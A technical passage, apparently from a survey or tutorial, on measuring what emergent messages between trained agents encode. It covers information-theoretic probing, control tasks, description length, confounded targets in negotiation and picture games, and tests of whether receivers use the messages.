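Accuracies on different targets are hard to compare. Predicting one of eleven utility values with 81% accuracy takes more information than predicting one of two card colours with 77% accuracy. Information theory measures both amounts in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a target variable *Y* measures the uncertainty of an observer who knows only how common each value is:

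*H*(*Y*) = −Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *p*(*y*) log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*y*)

Eleven equally common utilities have an entropy of log<sub>2</sub> 11, or 3.46 bits. The colour in the first card game has an entropy of 0.97 bits, slightly less than a coin toss, because 60% of the cards are red.

The conditional entropy *H*(*Y* | *M*) is the average uncertainty that remains after the observer sees the message *M*. Mutual information is the reduction:

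*I*(*Y*; *M*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *M*)

Conditional mutual information is the same reduction for an observer who already knows the task inputs *X*:

*I*(*Y*; *M* | *X*) = *H*(*Y* | *X*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*, *M*)

In the game where the sender's code for the colour depends on a lamp, the message alone carries 0 bits about the colour, but it carries 1 bit for an observer who can see the lamp. When the sender only reports the state of a lamp that predicts the colour 80% of the time, the message alone carries 0.28 bits about the colour, and an observer who can see the lamp learns nothing more about the colour from it.

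One clue can remove more uncertainty than another but improve accuracy less. Suppose that prosocial negotiators give each item type to whichever agent values it more. An observer who knows nothing about the game has 1.95 bits of uncertainty about each number in the accepted proposal. Seeing the pool removes 1.11 bits but leaves accuracy at 58%. Learning B's utilities as well removes only another 0.23 bits but raises accuracy to 79%. A clue improves accuracy only if it changes the observer's best guess, but it can also reduce uncertainty by ruling out other values.

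### From log loss to bits

Calculating mutual information exactly requires the true probability of each target value after each message. A probe estimates these probabilities, and its log loss measures how good the estimates are. The log loss is the average of −log<sub>2</sub> *q* over the test games, where *q* is the probability the probe gave to the correct answer. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1% gives a loss of 6.6 bits.

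Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, split the expected log loss into two parts:

expected log loss = *H*(*Y* | *M*) + estimation error

The estimation error is the average divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's, and it can't be negative. The expected log loss is therefore at least as large as the remaining uncertainty, which gives a lower bound on the information:

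*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≥ *H*(*Y*) − expected log loss

In the first card game, the probe's probabilities come from the training counts. Of the 65 training games with symbol A, 60 had a red card, so the probe gives red a probability of 92% after an A. Its log loss is 0.63 bits on the training games and 0.76 bits on the test games. The estimate of how much information the message carries is therefore 0.34 bits from the training games, but only 0.97 − 0.76 = 0.21 bits from the test games. With 100 test games, the lower estimate still has a standard error of about 0.10 bits, so it could exceed the true value by chance.

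The estimate also depends on whether the probe's confidence is justified. If the probe gave its preferred colour a probability of 99% in every game, its accuracy would still be 77%, but its log loss would rise to 1.54 bits and the estimated information would fall to −0.57 bits. Mutual information is never negative, so this result would show only that the probe's probabilities were worse predictions than the plain frequencies of the two colours.

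### What 81% accuracy implies

Cao and colleagues report the probe's accuracy but not its log loss. Fano's inequality can still turn an error rate *e* into a limit on the remaining uncertainty:

*H*(*Y* | *M*) ≤ *h*(*e*) + *e* log<sub>2</sub>(*K* − 1)

Here *K* is the number of possible values, and *h*(*e*) is the entropy of an event with probability *e*. The first term is the uncertainty about whether the probe's guess is right. The second is the uncertainty about which of the other values is correct if the guess is wrong.

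The following calculation is not in the paper. The probe had an error rate of 19% on B's utilities, so the remaining uncertainty is at most 0.70 + 0.63 = 1.33 bits per item type. If the eleven utilities are equally common, the messages carry at least 3.46 − 1.33 = 2.1 bits per item type. The probe also received the pool, which the game draws independently of the utilities, so the 2.1 bits are a lower bound on the conditional mutual information given the pool.

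Specifying B's utilities for all three item types takes 10.4 bits. At most 4.0 bits of that uncertainty remain, so the messages carry at least 6.4 bits about the utilities. A message of six symbols from an alphabet of eleven can hold 20.8 bits, twice what a complete report of the utilities would need, so the size of the channel doesn't explain the probe's errors.

The 2.1-bit figure assumes that all utilities are equally common in the recorded games. The baseline, which is the score of the best constant guess, would then be 9%, but it is 20%, which casts doubt on the assumption. Based on that baseline alone, the entropy of a utility could be as low as 2.32 bits, the value for five equally common utilities. The probe score would then guarantee only about 1.0 bit per item type.

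Fano's inequality also gives a bound for the worst case, in which the remaining 19% of probability is always spread evenly over the ten other values. If B instead reported the exact utility of every item type in the pool and nothing about absent ones, the best possible probe would score about 85%, and the messages would carry 2.9 bits per item type. Fano's inequality would guarantee only about 2.3 bits for that score. Reporting the log loss alongside the accuracy would show how much of this extra information a probe can recover.

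### Information that a probe can use

Mutual information includes everything that an observer with unlimited computing power could extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, restrict the observer to a set of models *V*, such as all linear classifiers. The uncertainty is then the lowest expected log loss that any model *f* in the set can achieve:

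*H*<sub>*V*</sub>(*Y* | *M*) = inf<sub>*f* ∈ *V*</sub> E[−log<sub>2</sub> *f*[*M*](*Y*)]

Usable information is the difference between the uncertainty without the message and the uncertainty with it:

*I*<sub>*V*</sub>(*M* → *Y*) = *H*<sub>*V*</sub>(*Y*) − *H*<sub>*V*</sub>(*Y* | *M*)

If *V* contains every possible model, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller set, it can be much lower. For example, if four messages are equally common, with AA and BB meaning red and AB and BA meaning blue, the mutual information between message and color is 1 bit. Linear probes can use none of it, but a small network can use all of it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear code can have high total information and low usable information.

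Computation can increase usable information but not mutual information. If a program recoded AA and BB as one symbol and AB and BA as another, linear probes could use the full bit. This doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, which applies only to observers without computational limits.

The same quantities can show which individual games mislead a probe. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) defines a pointwise version, which can be negative for a single example even when the average is positive. For a red card with symbol A, the card-game probe gives red a probability of 92%, up from 60% without a message, a gain of 0.62 bits. For a blue card with symbol A, the probability it gives blue falls from 40% to 8%, a loss of 2.38 bits.

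Conditional probing, which subtracts the input-only baseline from the full probe's score, also has a version in bits. If the score is log loss, Hewitt and colleagues show that the subtraction estimates

*I*<sub>*V*</sub>(*M* → *Y* | *X*) = *H*<sub>*V*</sub>(*Y* | *X*) − *H*<sub>*V*</sub>(*Y* | *X*, *M*)

They prove that this quantity is never negative if the models in *V* can ignore any of their inputs. A network whose first layer has fixed random weights might fail this condition, because that layer mixes the message with the task inputs. A trainable first layer can set the message's weights to zero. A measured value can still be negative when the probe has too little data.

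Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers above its word embeddings. When each layer was probed separately from the embeddings, the first had 0.20 bits more usable information about parts of speech than the embeddings, and the second had 0.16 bits more. When each layer's probe also received the embeddings, the gains were 0.22 and 0.20 bits. The difference between the layers fell from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, so about half of it came from information that the embeddings already supplied.

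### Should a probe be small or large?

Larger probes can extract more complicated codes, but they can also memorise more. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes can memorise on ELMo. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared. A probe can get these tags right only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

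| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The large network was barely more accurate than the linear probe on real tags but memorised random ones far better. Hewitt and Liang therefore advise choosing probes with both high accuracy and high selectivity. However, the linear probe also scored high on random tags, so it too memorised a lot. On a harder task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, networks were more accurate than the simpler probe even after Hewitt and Liang tuned them for selectivity. Some of the information about sentence structure was evidently in a form the simpler probe could not use.

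Pimentel and colleagues argue for the opposite policy of choosing the probe with the lowest expected log loss, whatever its size, because that probe gives the tightest lower bound on the information in the representation. They see no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation containing the information, because the probe can succeed only if the information is there. They also object that the best solution to a control task is pure memorisation, so selectivity rewards probes for memorising badly, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

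Their own experiment shows how hard it is to follow this advice. They trained 50 probes for each estimate and compared BERT, a language model that uses context, with fastText, whose word vectors do not. BERT's vectors determine the word, so in theory they contain at least as much information about its part of speech as fastText's do. But BERT's estimated advantage was positive in only five of eleven languages. It ranged from −0.13 bits in Turkish to 0.27 bits in Korean. The negative estimates must come from estimation error, which remained even with the best of the 50 probes.

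Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to learn the relation between representations and labels. Their online code works like this:

1. Two people have the same representations, but only one has the labels. They agree on a probe design and a training procedure.
2. The first person sends a small block of labels without using a probe, at a cost of log<sub>2</sub> *K* bits per label.
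3. Both train identical probes on the labels sent so far.
4. The first person uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block, at a cost equal to its log loss on that block.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until the second person has every label. The description length is the total number of bits sent.

Memorising labels takes a longer description than learning a simple rule, because the probe needs many labels before its predictions improve. On ELMo's first layer, Voita and Titov's network scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the description lengths were 96,000 bits for the real tags and 515,000 for the random ones. On the word embeddings, accuracy was higher for random tags (96.3%) than for real ones (93.7%), but the random tags still took 302,000 bits, compared with 173,000 for the real ones.

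Voita and Titov also tested a variational code, which counts the number of bits needed to describe the probe's weights. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports earlier evidence that such codes often give loose estimates, while online codes give much tighter ones. In Voita and Titov's experiment, however, the variational lengths were slightly shorter, at 85,000 and 470,000 bits on the first layer, and both methods led to the same conclusion. The online code is easier to apply to an existing probe because it only requires retraining the probe on growing subsets of the data.

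The strongest probe gives the best estimate of how much information is present, while description length measures how easily a given kind of probe can learn to extract it. Selectivity is mainly useful for checking whether a probe could have achieved a high score by memorisation.

### Control tasks in later work

Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds them for part-of-speech tagging, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the target.

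*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges this interpretation. Its probe, which trains a prompt for the language model instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on random tags, about 20 points below its score on real ones. It had the worst selectivity of the probes compared, although the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that a representation contains no information about randomly chosen labels. Each random tag depends only on the word, and the representation identifies the word, so it already contains the information needed to predict the tag once the tag assignments are known.

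*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that much of the dispute is about method. Hewitt and Liang correct a probe's score by randomising the labels. The paper finds this equivalent to randomising the representations, which is an alternative to Pimentel and colleagues' fixed controls.

A control task can also test whether a probe relies on a clue other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from earlier in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main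 analysis beat the second control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they must have detected more than position. In a negotiation, the same controls could test whether a probe relies on the turn number.

### Probes for sequences of symbols

A direct copy of Hewitt and Liang's control task would give every distinct message a random label. In the first card game, the probe would memorise the labels for the four symbols and score 100%, so its selectivity would be 77 − 100 = −23 points. That negative score would not be evidence against the probe, which has only four messages to learn. If every message in the test games is new, however, no probe can predict the random labels better than chance. Control tasks are therefore most useful when many messages recur but there are too many for a small probe to memorise.

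Pimentel and colleagues' argument for strong probes applies better to messages than to language models' internal states. They point out that BERT's vectors for a sentence determine the sentence, so together they contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would reveal facts about language instead of facts about BERT. But B's messages may not preserve its utilities, so the amount of information in them has to be estimated, and a stronger probe can give a better estimate.

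Description length shows how much a probe must learn to decode a message, which neither accuracy nor mutual information can show. Suppose one sender reports its three utilities in order, using one symbol for each, while another assigns a random three-symbol string to each of the 1,330 possible sets of utilities. Both codes carry 10.4 bits, and with 10,000 training games a large enough probe could decode either almost perfectly. After 1,000 games, however, the probe would still not have seen about 47% of the second sender's strings. In the ideal case, learning the first code means learning the meanings of 33 symbols (eleven in each position), which takes about 114 bits. Learning the second requires a separate entry for every string, which takes up to 13,800 bits.

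A linear probe can decode the first of these codes, but not most codes that depend on combinations of symbols. For a message of six symbols from an alphabet of eleven, one-hot encoding gives 66 inputs. Adding an input for every pair of symbols in every two positions would let a linear probe use pairs, but would require 1,815 more inputs. An LSTM can learn rules that involve two or more symbols without these added inputs.

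It therefore makes sense to train several probes of increasing flexibility on the same games. If the LSTM has a much lower log loss than the linear probe, the code probably depends on combinations of symbols or their order. If the linear probe does better, the LSTM may have overfitted. The researcher should choose the probe with the lowest log loss on validation games, whatever its size, and then estimate the information on separate test games.

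### Limits on what a sample can show

A probe gives only a lower bound on the information in a channel, so a low score doesn't show that the channel is empty. The probe may be too simple for the code or have too few training games, and a message that carries no information about one target may be informative about another. The entropy of *M* gives an upper bound, because *I*(*Y*; *M*) can't exceed it, and this entropy is zero for a sender that always emits the same string.

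Large amounts of information are also hard to certify. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that if a method makes no assumptions about the distribution, a high-confidence lower bound on mutual information estimated from *N* samples can't be larger than about ln *N*. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) concludes from this that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the mutual information.

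The reason lies in rare events. Mutual information compares real pairs of messages and targets with randomly matched ones. If one in *N* randomly matched pairs looks exactly like a real pair, then real pairs are at most *N* times as likely as under random matching, which limits the information to log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits. But a sample of *N* randomly matched pairs has about a 37% chance of containing none of these lookalikes, so a cautious method can't rule out that they occur at this rate.

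With 1,280 games, the limit is about 10.3 bits, and certifying the full 20.8 bits of a six-symbol message would take about 1.8 million games. The limit hardly matters for a single utility, which has at most 3.46 bits of entropy. It also doesn't apply in the same way when the researcher knows the target's distribution, as with utilities, whose distribution is set by the rules of the negotiation game. The vectors that language models exchange could in principle carry hundreds of bits about targets with unknown distributions, and certifying that much information would take more samples than anyone could collect.

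Sampling error can matter long before this limit does. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives a general formula based on counts of every combination of message and target. Under that formula, it would take about 490,000 games to estimate the information in the first card game to within 0.1 bits with 95% confidence. The formula allows for the worst case and gives both an upper and a lower bound. The paper also derives a tighter version that uses the observed distribution. A probe's lower bound needs far fewer games because it requires only an average log loss. With 10,000 test games, its standard error in the card game would be about 0.01 bits.

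Zhang and Emu cite McAllester and Stratos's result and treat their estimates for language models as lower bounds on the information in the channel. Their target, whether the sender's answer is correct, carries at most 1 bit, so sampling error is the more immediate problem. Their experiments use 40 to 100 questions per model and benchmark. If log losses varied as much as in the card game, 40 questions would give a standard error of about 0.15 bits.

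## If a probe can predict something, is that what the message means?

A probe can succeed because the messages encode its target, or because they encode something correlated with it. In the negotiation game, probes predicted both B's utilities (81%) and the accepted proposal (80%) from the same transcripts. Prosocial agents divide the items according to their utilities, so the two targets are related. B might be telling A how much it values each item, or which items it plans to keep.

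In the recorded game, B's message (6, 6, 6, 4, 7, 4) could equally encode B's utilities of 7, 0 and 10 or its hidden proposal to keep four peppers, no cherries and one strawberry.

The scores Cao and colleagues report make it unlikely that the messages carry only a bare plan. Suppose B told A only whether it wanted each type of item. A probe could then predict at most two of the eleven utilities, one for "wanted" and one for "not wanted". If all eleven were equally common, it would be right at most 2/11, or 18%, of the time. Even if the most common utility made up 20% of cases, as the all-zero baseline suggests, the limit would be 40%, far below the reported 81%.

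The 80% for the proposal is close to the 79% expected if B reported only its utilities, so it is not separate evidence of a plan. B also cannot announce the final division in advance, because it never learns A's utilities.

### Tests that separate correlated targets

Comparing the accuracies for two targets can be misleading. In an invented game with one item, B's utility is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10, and B plans to ask for the item if the utility is 6 or more. The table gives the best possible accuracies for three codes that B might use.

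| What B sends | Utility, from message | Plan, from message | Utility, from plan | Utility, from plan and message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its exact utility | 100% | 100% | 18% | 100% |
| Low (0–3), medium (4–7) or high (8–10) | 27% | 82% | 18% | 36% |
| Its plan | 18% | 100% | 18% | 18% |

With the low-medium-high code, a probe predicts the plan much better than the utility, although B is reporting its utility in rough terms. The last two columns show this using conditional probing, which adds the rival target to the task inputs. If B sent only its plan, the message would not help a probe that already knew the plan to predict the utility, but here it doubles the accuracy from 18% to 36%. The test works in only one direction here, because the utility determines the plan, so the message can't add anything for a probe that already knows the utility.

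A researcher can also hold one variable fixed by replaying a game with altered inputs. Raising B's utility for peppers from 7 to 8 would probably leave its plan unchanged, which the researcher can check in the log of hidden proposals. If B's messages often change when its plan doesn't, they encode more than the plan. Removing a pepper from the pool changes the plan without changing the utilities. A new message would be weaker evidence in that case, because both agents see the pool and B might use a different code for each pool.

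Probing each turn and each speaker separately narrows the possibilities further. A's opening message can't depend on B's utilities, because A has received nothing from B. A could use its next message to announce the division it has chosen. A single probe on the whole transcript would mix this announcement with B's report.

The surest test is a game in which the speaker can convey one of the two meanings but not the other. *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (Cope and McBurney, 2025) describes a speaker that guides a listener across a grid of 25 tiles. "Go up!" and "Go to tile 9!" might lead to the same moves, but a code for directions needs four messages and a code for destinations needs 25. In their game, the speaker sees the goal but not the listener's position, so it can't give directions. Similarly, if negotiator B couldn't see the pool, it could report its utilities but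 not how many peppers it planned to keep. But a new game usually requires newly trained agents, which may develop a different code from the one under study.

### Agents that communicate about noise

All these tests compare meanings that the researcher has thought of. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, studied agents whose code probably depended on features that nobody would have chosen to probe for. The sender saw two photographs from different categories, such as a beaver and a bayonet, and sent one of 100 symbols to indicate which was the target. The receiver saw the same two photographs in one version of the game, and different photographs from the same two categories in the other. The second version should have encouraged the agents to communicate about the categories.

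Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with vectors of random numbers. The table shows how often the receiver picked correctly in each test, for the best training run of each kind. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Training game | Same photographs | Different photographs | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

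The noise contained no objects, so the agents could evidently communicate without recognising any. Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that training had taught them nothing about categories. The noise result alone does not establish this, because a network that scores pictures by how dog-like they are also gives noise a score. Two agents could use that score to pick the more dog-like of two random vectors.

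The agents' internal representations give a better reason to doubt that they used categories. Bouchacourt and Baroni measured the similarity between each agent's representations of every pair of test photographs, and correlated these similarities with those of the other agent and of the original input. After successful training on the same photographs, the correlation was 0.98 between the two agents but only 0.33 between either agent and the input. Photographs of the same category had become less alike in the sender's representations. The similarity of two avocados fell from 0.82 to −0.27, while that of a cabin and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. A representation based on categories should have kept the avocados similar. Training on different photographs had a similar but weaker effect, although only 19 of its 100 runs succeeded.

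Bouchacourt and Baroni also argue that the sender compares the two inputs instead of naming the target. When they made the other vector the target, the sender's most probable symbol changed for over 99% of noise pairs. But any successful code has to change the symbol, including one that names each vector separately, because the receiver can't find the target if both targets produce the same symbol. A better test would be to keep the target and replace the other vector, since only a sender that compares the inputs should then change its symbol.

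If the sender compares pictures, a message may not mean "dog" even when a probe predicts that label from it perfectly. Suppose it sends A when the target is the brighter of two pictures and B when the target is the darker. If every pair contains a polar bear and a raven, and the bear is always brighter, a probe for the species will score 100%. But given two polar bears, the sender will use A for the brighter one and B for the darker. In Bouchacourt and Baroni's training pairs, the two pictures always came from different categories, so test pairs from a single category could expose this kind of code.

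*Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* proves that the picking game doesn't reward meaningful categories. Its proof covers a sender that sees only the target, a receiver that can learn any rule, and pictures drawn independently. With two pictures to choose from, the best codes are those that minimise

Σ<sub>*m*</sub> *P*(*m*)²

where *P*(*m*) is the share of pictures that get message *m*. This sum is the probability that both pictures have the same message, in which case the receiver has to guess. It depends on how many pictures share each message but not on which ones. A sender that assigned 100 symbols to pictures at random, in equal shares, could therefore succeed 99.5% of the time. A probe for dogs would find almost nothing in its messages if each symbol covered many pictures.

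When the receiver has to reconstruct the picture instead of picking it out, its best guess for each message is the average of the pictures that share it, so the error is smallest when those pictures are alike. In an experiment with coloured shapes, messages from reconstruction agents reduced the variance among pictures sharing a message by 48% compared with random assignment, while messages from picking agents reduced it by 18%. The picking agents' code was therefore not arbitrary, even though they could have earned the same reward with an arbitrary one. *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024) found a similar limit in agents that could tell ordinary photographs apart but struggled with Winoground, a set of image pairs whose captions contain the same words in a different order.

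### Fruits and tools

A year later, the same researchers decoded conversations in which each agent had something different to describe. In the game from Bouchacourt and Baroni's *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (2019), one agent gets a fruit and the other gets two tools. They take turns sending one of ten symbols until either agent picks a tool, and both get a reward if it is the better tool for the fruit. Communication raised their success rate from 88.5% to 97.4%.

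The researchers trained a recurrent network with a linear output layer to identify the fruit and each tool from the messages in successful games. They ran it on the whole conversation and on each player's messages separately. The baseline predicts categories according to how common they are in the training data.

| Messages used | Fruit | Tool 1 | Tool 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players' | 37% | 31% | 24% |
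| Fruit player's | 37% | 23% | 17% |
| Tool player's | 14% | 32% | 25% |
| Baseline | 6% | 9% | 8% |

Each player's messages were most informative about its own objects. The 37% score for the fruit is better than it looks, because a player that sends only one of ten symbols can identify at most 10 of 21 equally common fruits, or 48%.

Each player's messages also predicted the other player's objects better than the baseline. Bouchacourt and Baroni suggest that this could come from correlations between fruits and tools, or from something more like asking questions. Using only successful games could create such a correlation, but this excluded only about 3% of games. A simpler explanation is that a player's replies depend on the symbols it has just received. A researcher could test this by probing the fruit player's first symbol in games where that player moves first. If that symbol still predicted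 the tools, a correlation in the data would have to be the reason.

The fruit scores don't show whether the players identify fruits or only their useful properties. The reward depends on properties such as hardness and having a pit, so a symbol for "hard" would also help a classifier recognise apples. Individual apples differ in hardness, so if the symbol changes with hardness among apples, it encodes more than the category. The tools allow another check, because some of their features, such as having a handle, don't affect the reward. If a probe given a tool's useful features predicts the handle better when it also receives the message, the message encodes more than usefulness.

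### Different pairs, different codes

The two agents in the fruit game communicated successfully but used different codes, even though both had learned to play both roles. When Bouchacourt and Baroni made an agent play with a copy of itself, its success rate fell to 67%, below the 88.5% of agents trained without communication. They also trained the classifier on conversations in which agent A had the fruit and tested it on conversations about the same objects with the roles reversed. Accuracy on the fruit fell from 42% to 6.8%, close to the baseline of 6.4%. A probe trained on one agent can therefore fail even on that agent's partner.

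Codes can also differ among agents that share a partner. In the negotiation study, one prosocial A had five partners. The ten pairwise correlations in those partners' use of symbol pairs ranged from −0.23 to 0.27 and averaged 0.01, so knowing which pairs one partner used most was almost no help in guessing which pairs another used most.

However, these correlations compare how often the partners used each pair of symbols, not what they used the pair for. The partners' codes probably did not contradict each other much, because A was not told which partner it was playing with and had no memory of earlier turns, so it had to treat the same string the same way whoever sent it. The group still reached 98% of the maximum reward, compared with 95% for pairs without communication. With about 1.8 million possible strings, the partners could have used mostly different strings for similar utilities,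 like synonyms. A probe trained on one partner would then fail on another because it had never seen those strings, and a probe trained on all five might decode them all.

Pairs that train separately share no partner, so their codes can contradict each other. If one pair uses A for red and B for blue, and another uses A for blue and B for red, a separate probe for each pair can score 100%. A probe trained on both pairs' messages scores 50%, as if the symbols carried no information. With ten pairs that each choose one of these codes at random, the best rule for the pooled messages would be right about 62% of the time on average.

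Adding the pair's identity as an input to the probe can solve the problem, but only if the probe can combine it with the message. A linear probe fails for the same reason as in the earlier card game, where the lamp had the role that the pair has here. Training a separate probe for each pair is simpler. The scores don't depend on which symbols a pair uses, so the researcher can compare them across pairs for each target.

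### Choosing the targets

A probe for species would never reveal that a sender compares brightness, but predicting the message from the probed property can show that the message also depends on something else. When agents always take their most probable action, the sender's inputs determine its message. So if B's messages vary among games with the same utilities, they must also depend on the pool or on A's last message.

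Testing a probe on more targets makes it more likely that at least one will pass by chance. If the messages in the negotiation game were meaningless and the tests for the probe's nine targets were independent, there would be a 37% chance that at least one target passed a test with a 5% false positive rate. Probing each of four turns separately would require 36 tests and raise that chance to 84%.

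*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis did not correct for the number of tests. The paper reproduces the problem with a version of BERT with random weights. Some of the many combinations of layer and direction in the network's activations correlated significantly, at the usual 5% level, with whether a film review was positive.

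The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 36 tests, the threshold is 0.14%, and a permutation test needs at least 719 shuffles to produce a p-value that low. With simulated agents, a researcher can take a less strict approach. They can try many targets on one batch of games, then test only the most promising ones on a new batch.

Neither method identifies what a genuine dependence means. Probes on the random version of BERT also predicted sentiment better than chance, presumably because even random layers pass on information about the words in a review. In such cases the score is real, but it doesn't show that the network has learned anything about sentiment. (An untrained-sender control addresses the same problem for messages.)

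*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats correlated explanations as a problem of identifiability. A question is identifiable if the available evidence could single out one answer. If it can't, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits. For B, these would include its exact utilities, its rounded utilities, and any mixture of utilities and plan that could produce the 81%. Larger samples of the same games would measure each score more precisely but might never distinguish between these explanations. Games in which the explanations predict different messages could distinguish between them.

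### Decoding by assuming that agents maximise reward

A probe needs examples labelled with the true value of its target. Cope and McBurney propose a way to decode messages when the observer never sees the hidden variable. Their method assumes that the agents act to maximise their reward.

They illustrate it on a grid of four columns and four rows. A listener receives a message and moves right, right and up to reach its goal. The observer sees the message and the moves but neither the starting tile nor the goal. If the listener wastes no moves, it must have ended in one of the two right-hand columns and one of the top three rows, which leaves six possible goals. In another game, the same message leads the listener to move down twice. That goal must be in the bottom two rows, and only two tiles fit both games. If the listener moves left once in a third game with the same message, the goal can't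 be in the right-hand column, and one tile remains.

Their learned decoder automates this reasoning on a five-by-five grid. It predicts the goal from the message, and the listener's starting position from the message and the moves. It then simulates the game with a trained policy and adjusts its predictions until the policy would choose the moves the listener made. The decoder never receives the correct goal during training.

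The decoder identified 12 of the 25 goals exactly. It chose a neighbouring tile for another 12 and a tile two steps away for the last. Random guessing would identify 4% of goals and come within one step of 17%, so the decoder had clearly learned what the messages were about. Its errors also suggest that it had learned which messages referred to places near each other.

These results depend on favourable conditions. The observer knew the rules of the game, and the decoder used the same policy that produced the listener's moves. Cope and McBurney also wrote the code, assigning one message to each goal, so they have not yet tested the method on a code that agents developed. The speaker and listener shared no observations, so the meaning of a message could not depend on context, whereas the meaning of B's messages might depend on the pool.

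The assumption about reward partly replaces the labels that a probe needs, and it can be wrong. In the negotiation game, an observer who knew that A was prosocial could infer from the final division which items B valued more than A did. By comparing many games with the same message, the observer could narrow down B's utilities. If A were actually selfish, the same reasoning would give the wrong utilities. Cope and McBurney suggest that their approach might help decode covert signals between language models, but an observer would often have to guess what those models were trying to achieve.

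## Does the receiving agent use what the probe finds?

An agent can reveal its next move in message after message without any other agent reacting. Lowe and colleagues found this in very simple games and traced it to how they had built the agents.

### Messages that predict moves but change nothing

In the smallest version of the game, two agents each choose one of two moves at the same time. Both see a table that gives each agent's reward for every combination of moves. Before moving, they take turns sending each other one of four symbols. Lowe and colleagues drew new rewards for every round, because agents that always played with the same table did not learn to communicate. Larger versions had four moves and six symbols, or eight moves and ten symbols.

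To test whether messages indicated moves, they used speaker consistency, which is the mutual information between an agent's message *m* and its own next move *a*:

SC = Σ<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>*m*</sub> *p*(*a*, *m*) ln [*p*(*a*, *m*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*m*))]

The formula uses natural logarithms, so scores are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). With two equally common moves, the maximum is ln 2, or 0.693. Trained agents scored 0.202, about what they would score if the coming move could be predicted correctly from each symbol 80% of the time. Random symbols scored 0.001.

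By this measure the agents seemed to be announcing their moves. Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents under three altered conditions.

| Training condition | SC, two moves | SC, four moves | SC, eight moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Receivers get random symbols | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message layer left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for moves and messages | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

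In the second row, a random symbol replaced every message throughout training, before the other agent received it. Sending an informative message therefore could not increase an agent's reward, yet the messages were as informative as usual. The average reward in the two-move game was also nearly the same in all four conditions, between 1.39 and 1.43.

This happened because each agent computed its moves and messages from the same features. Suppose the last shared layer has a feature that is positive when the agent is about to make its first move and negative when it is about to make its second. Training produces such features because the move layer needs them. Suppose also that the message layer multiplies this feature by random weights of 0.7, 0.1, −0.4 and −0.9 to score the symbols A, B, C and D. A gets the highest score when the feature is positive, and D gets the highest score when it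 is negative. The symbol therefore indicates the move, although nobody trained the message layer to do this.

With separate networks, the message layer could no longer use these features, and speaker consistency mostly disappeared. Lowe and colleagues write that it disappeared completely, but in the four-move game it was still 0.124, compared with 0.008 for random symbols. Shared features explain most of the effect, but perhaps not all of it. The same pattern appeared when the agents played repeated rounds and remembered the last five. Lowe and colleagues expect it to occur occasionally in other work, since many agents use the same layers for moves and messages.

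The negotiation study could have the same problem. If B's network computes its proposals and messages from shared features, B's messages might reveal its utilities as a by-product. But the prosocial A has to weigh its own utilities against B's to divide the items, so its features must represent them too, and the probe predicted A's utilities only 26% of the time. Leakage is evidently not automatic in these agents, and the probe's 81% accuracy on B's utilities is more likely to come from training on the channel.

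### Measuring the receiver's response

One direct way to test whether the receiver uses a message is to change the message and observe how the receiver responds. Lowe and colleagues do this with a measure they call the causal influence of communication, or CIC. In each game, they give the receiver every possible message in turn while holding its observation fixed, and record the probabilities of its moves. They weight each message by how likely the sender was to send it, then calculate the mutual information between the message and the receiver's move within that game. The CIC is the average over games.

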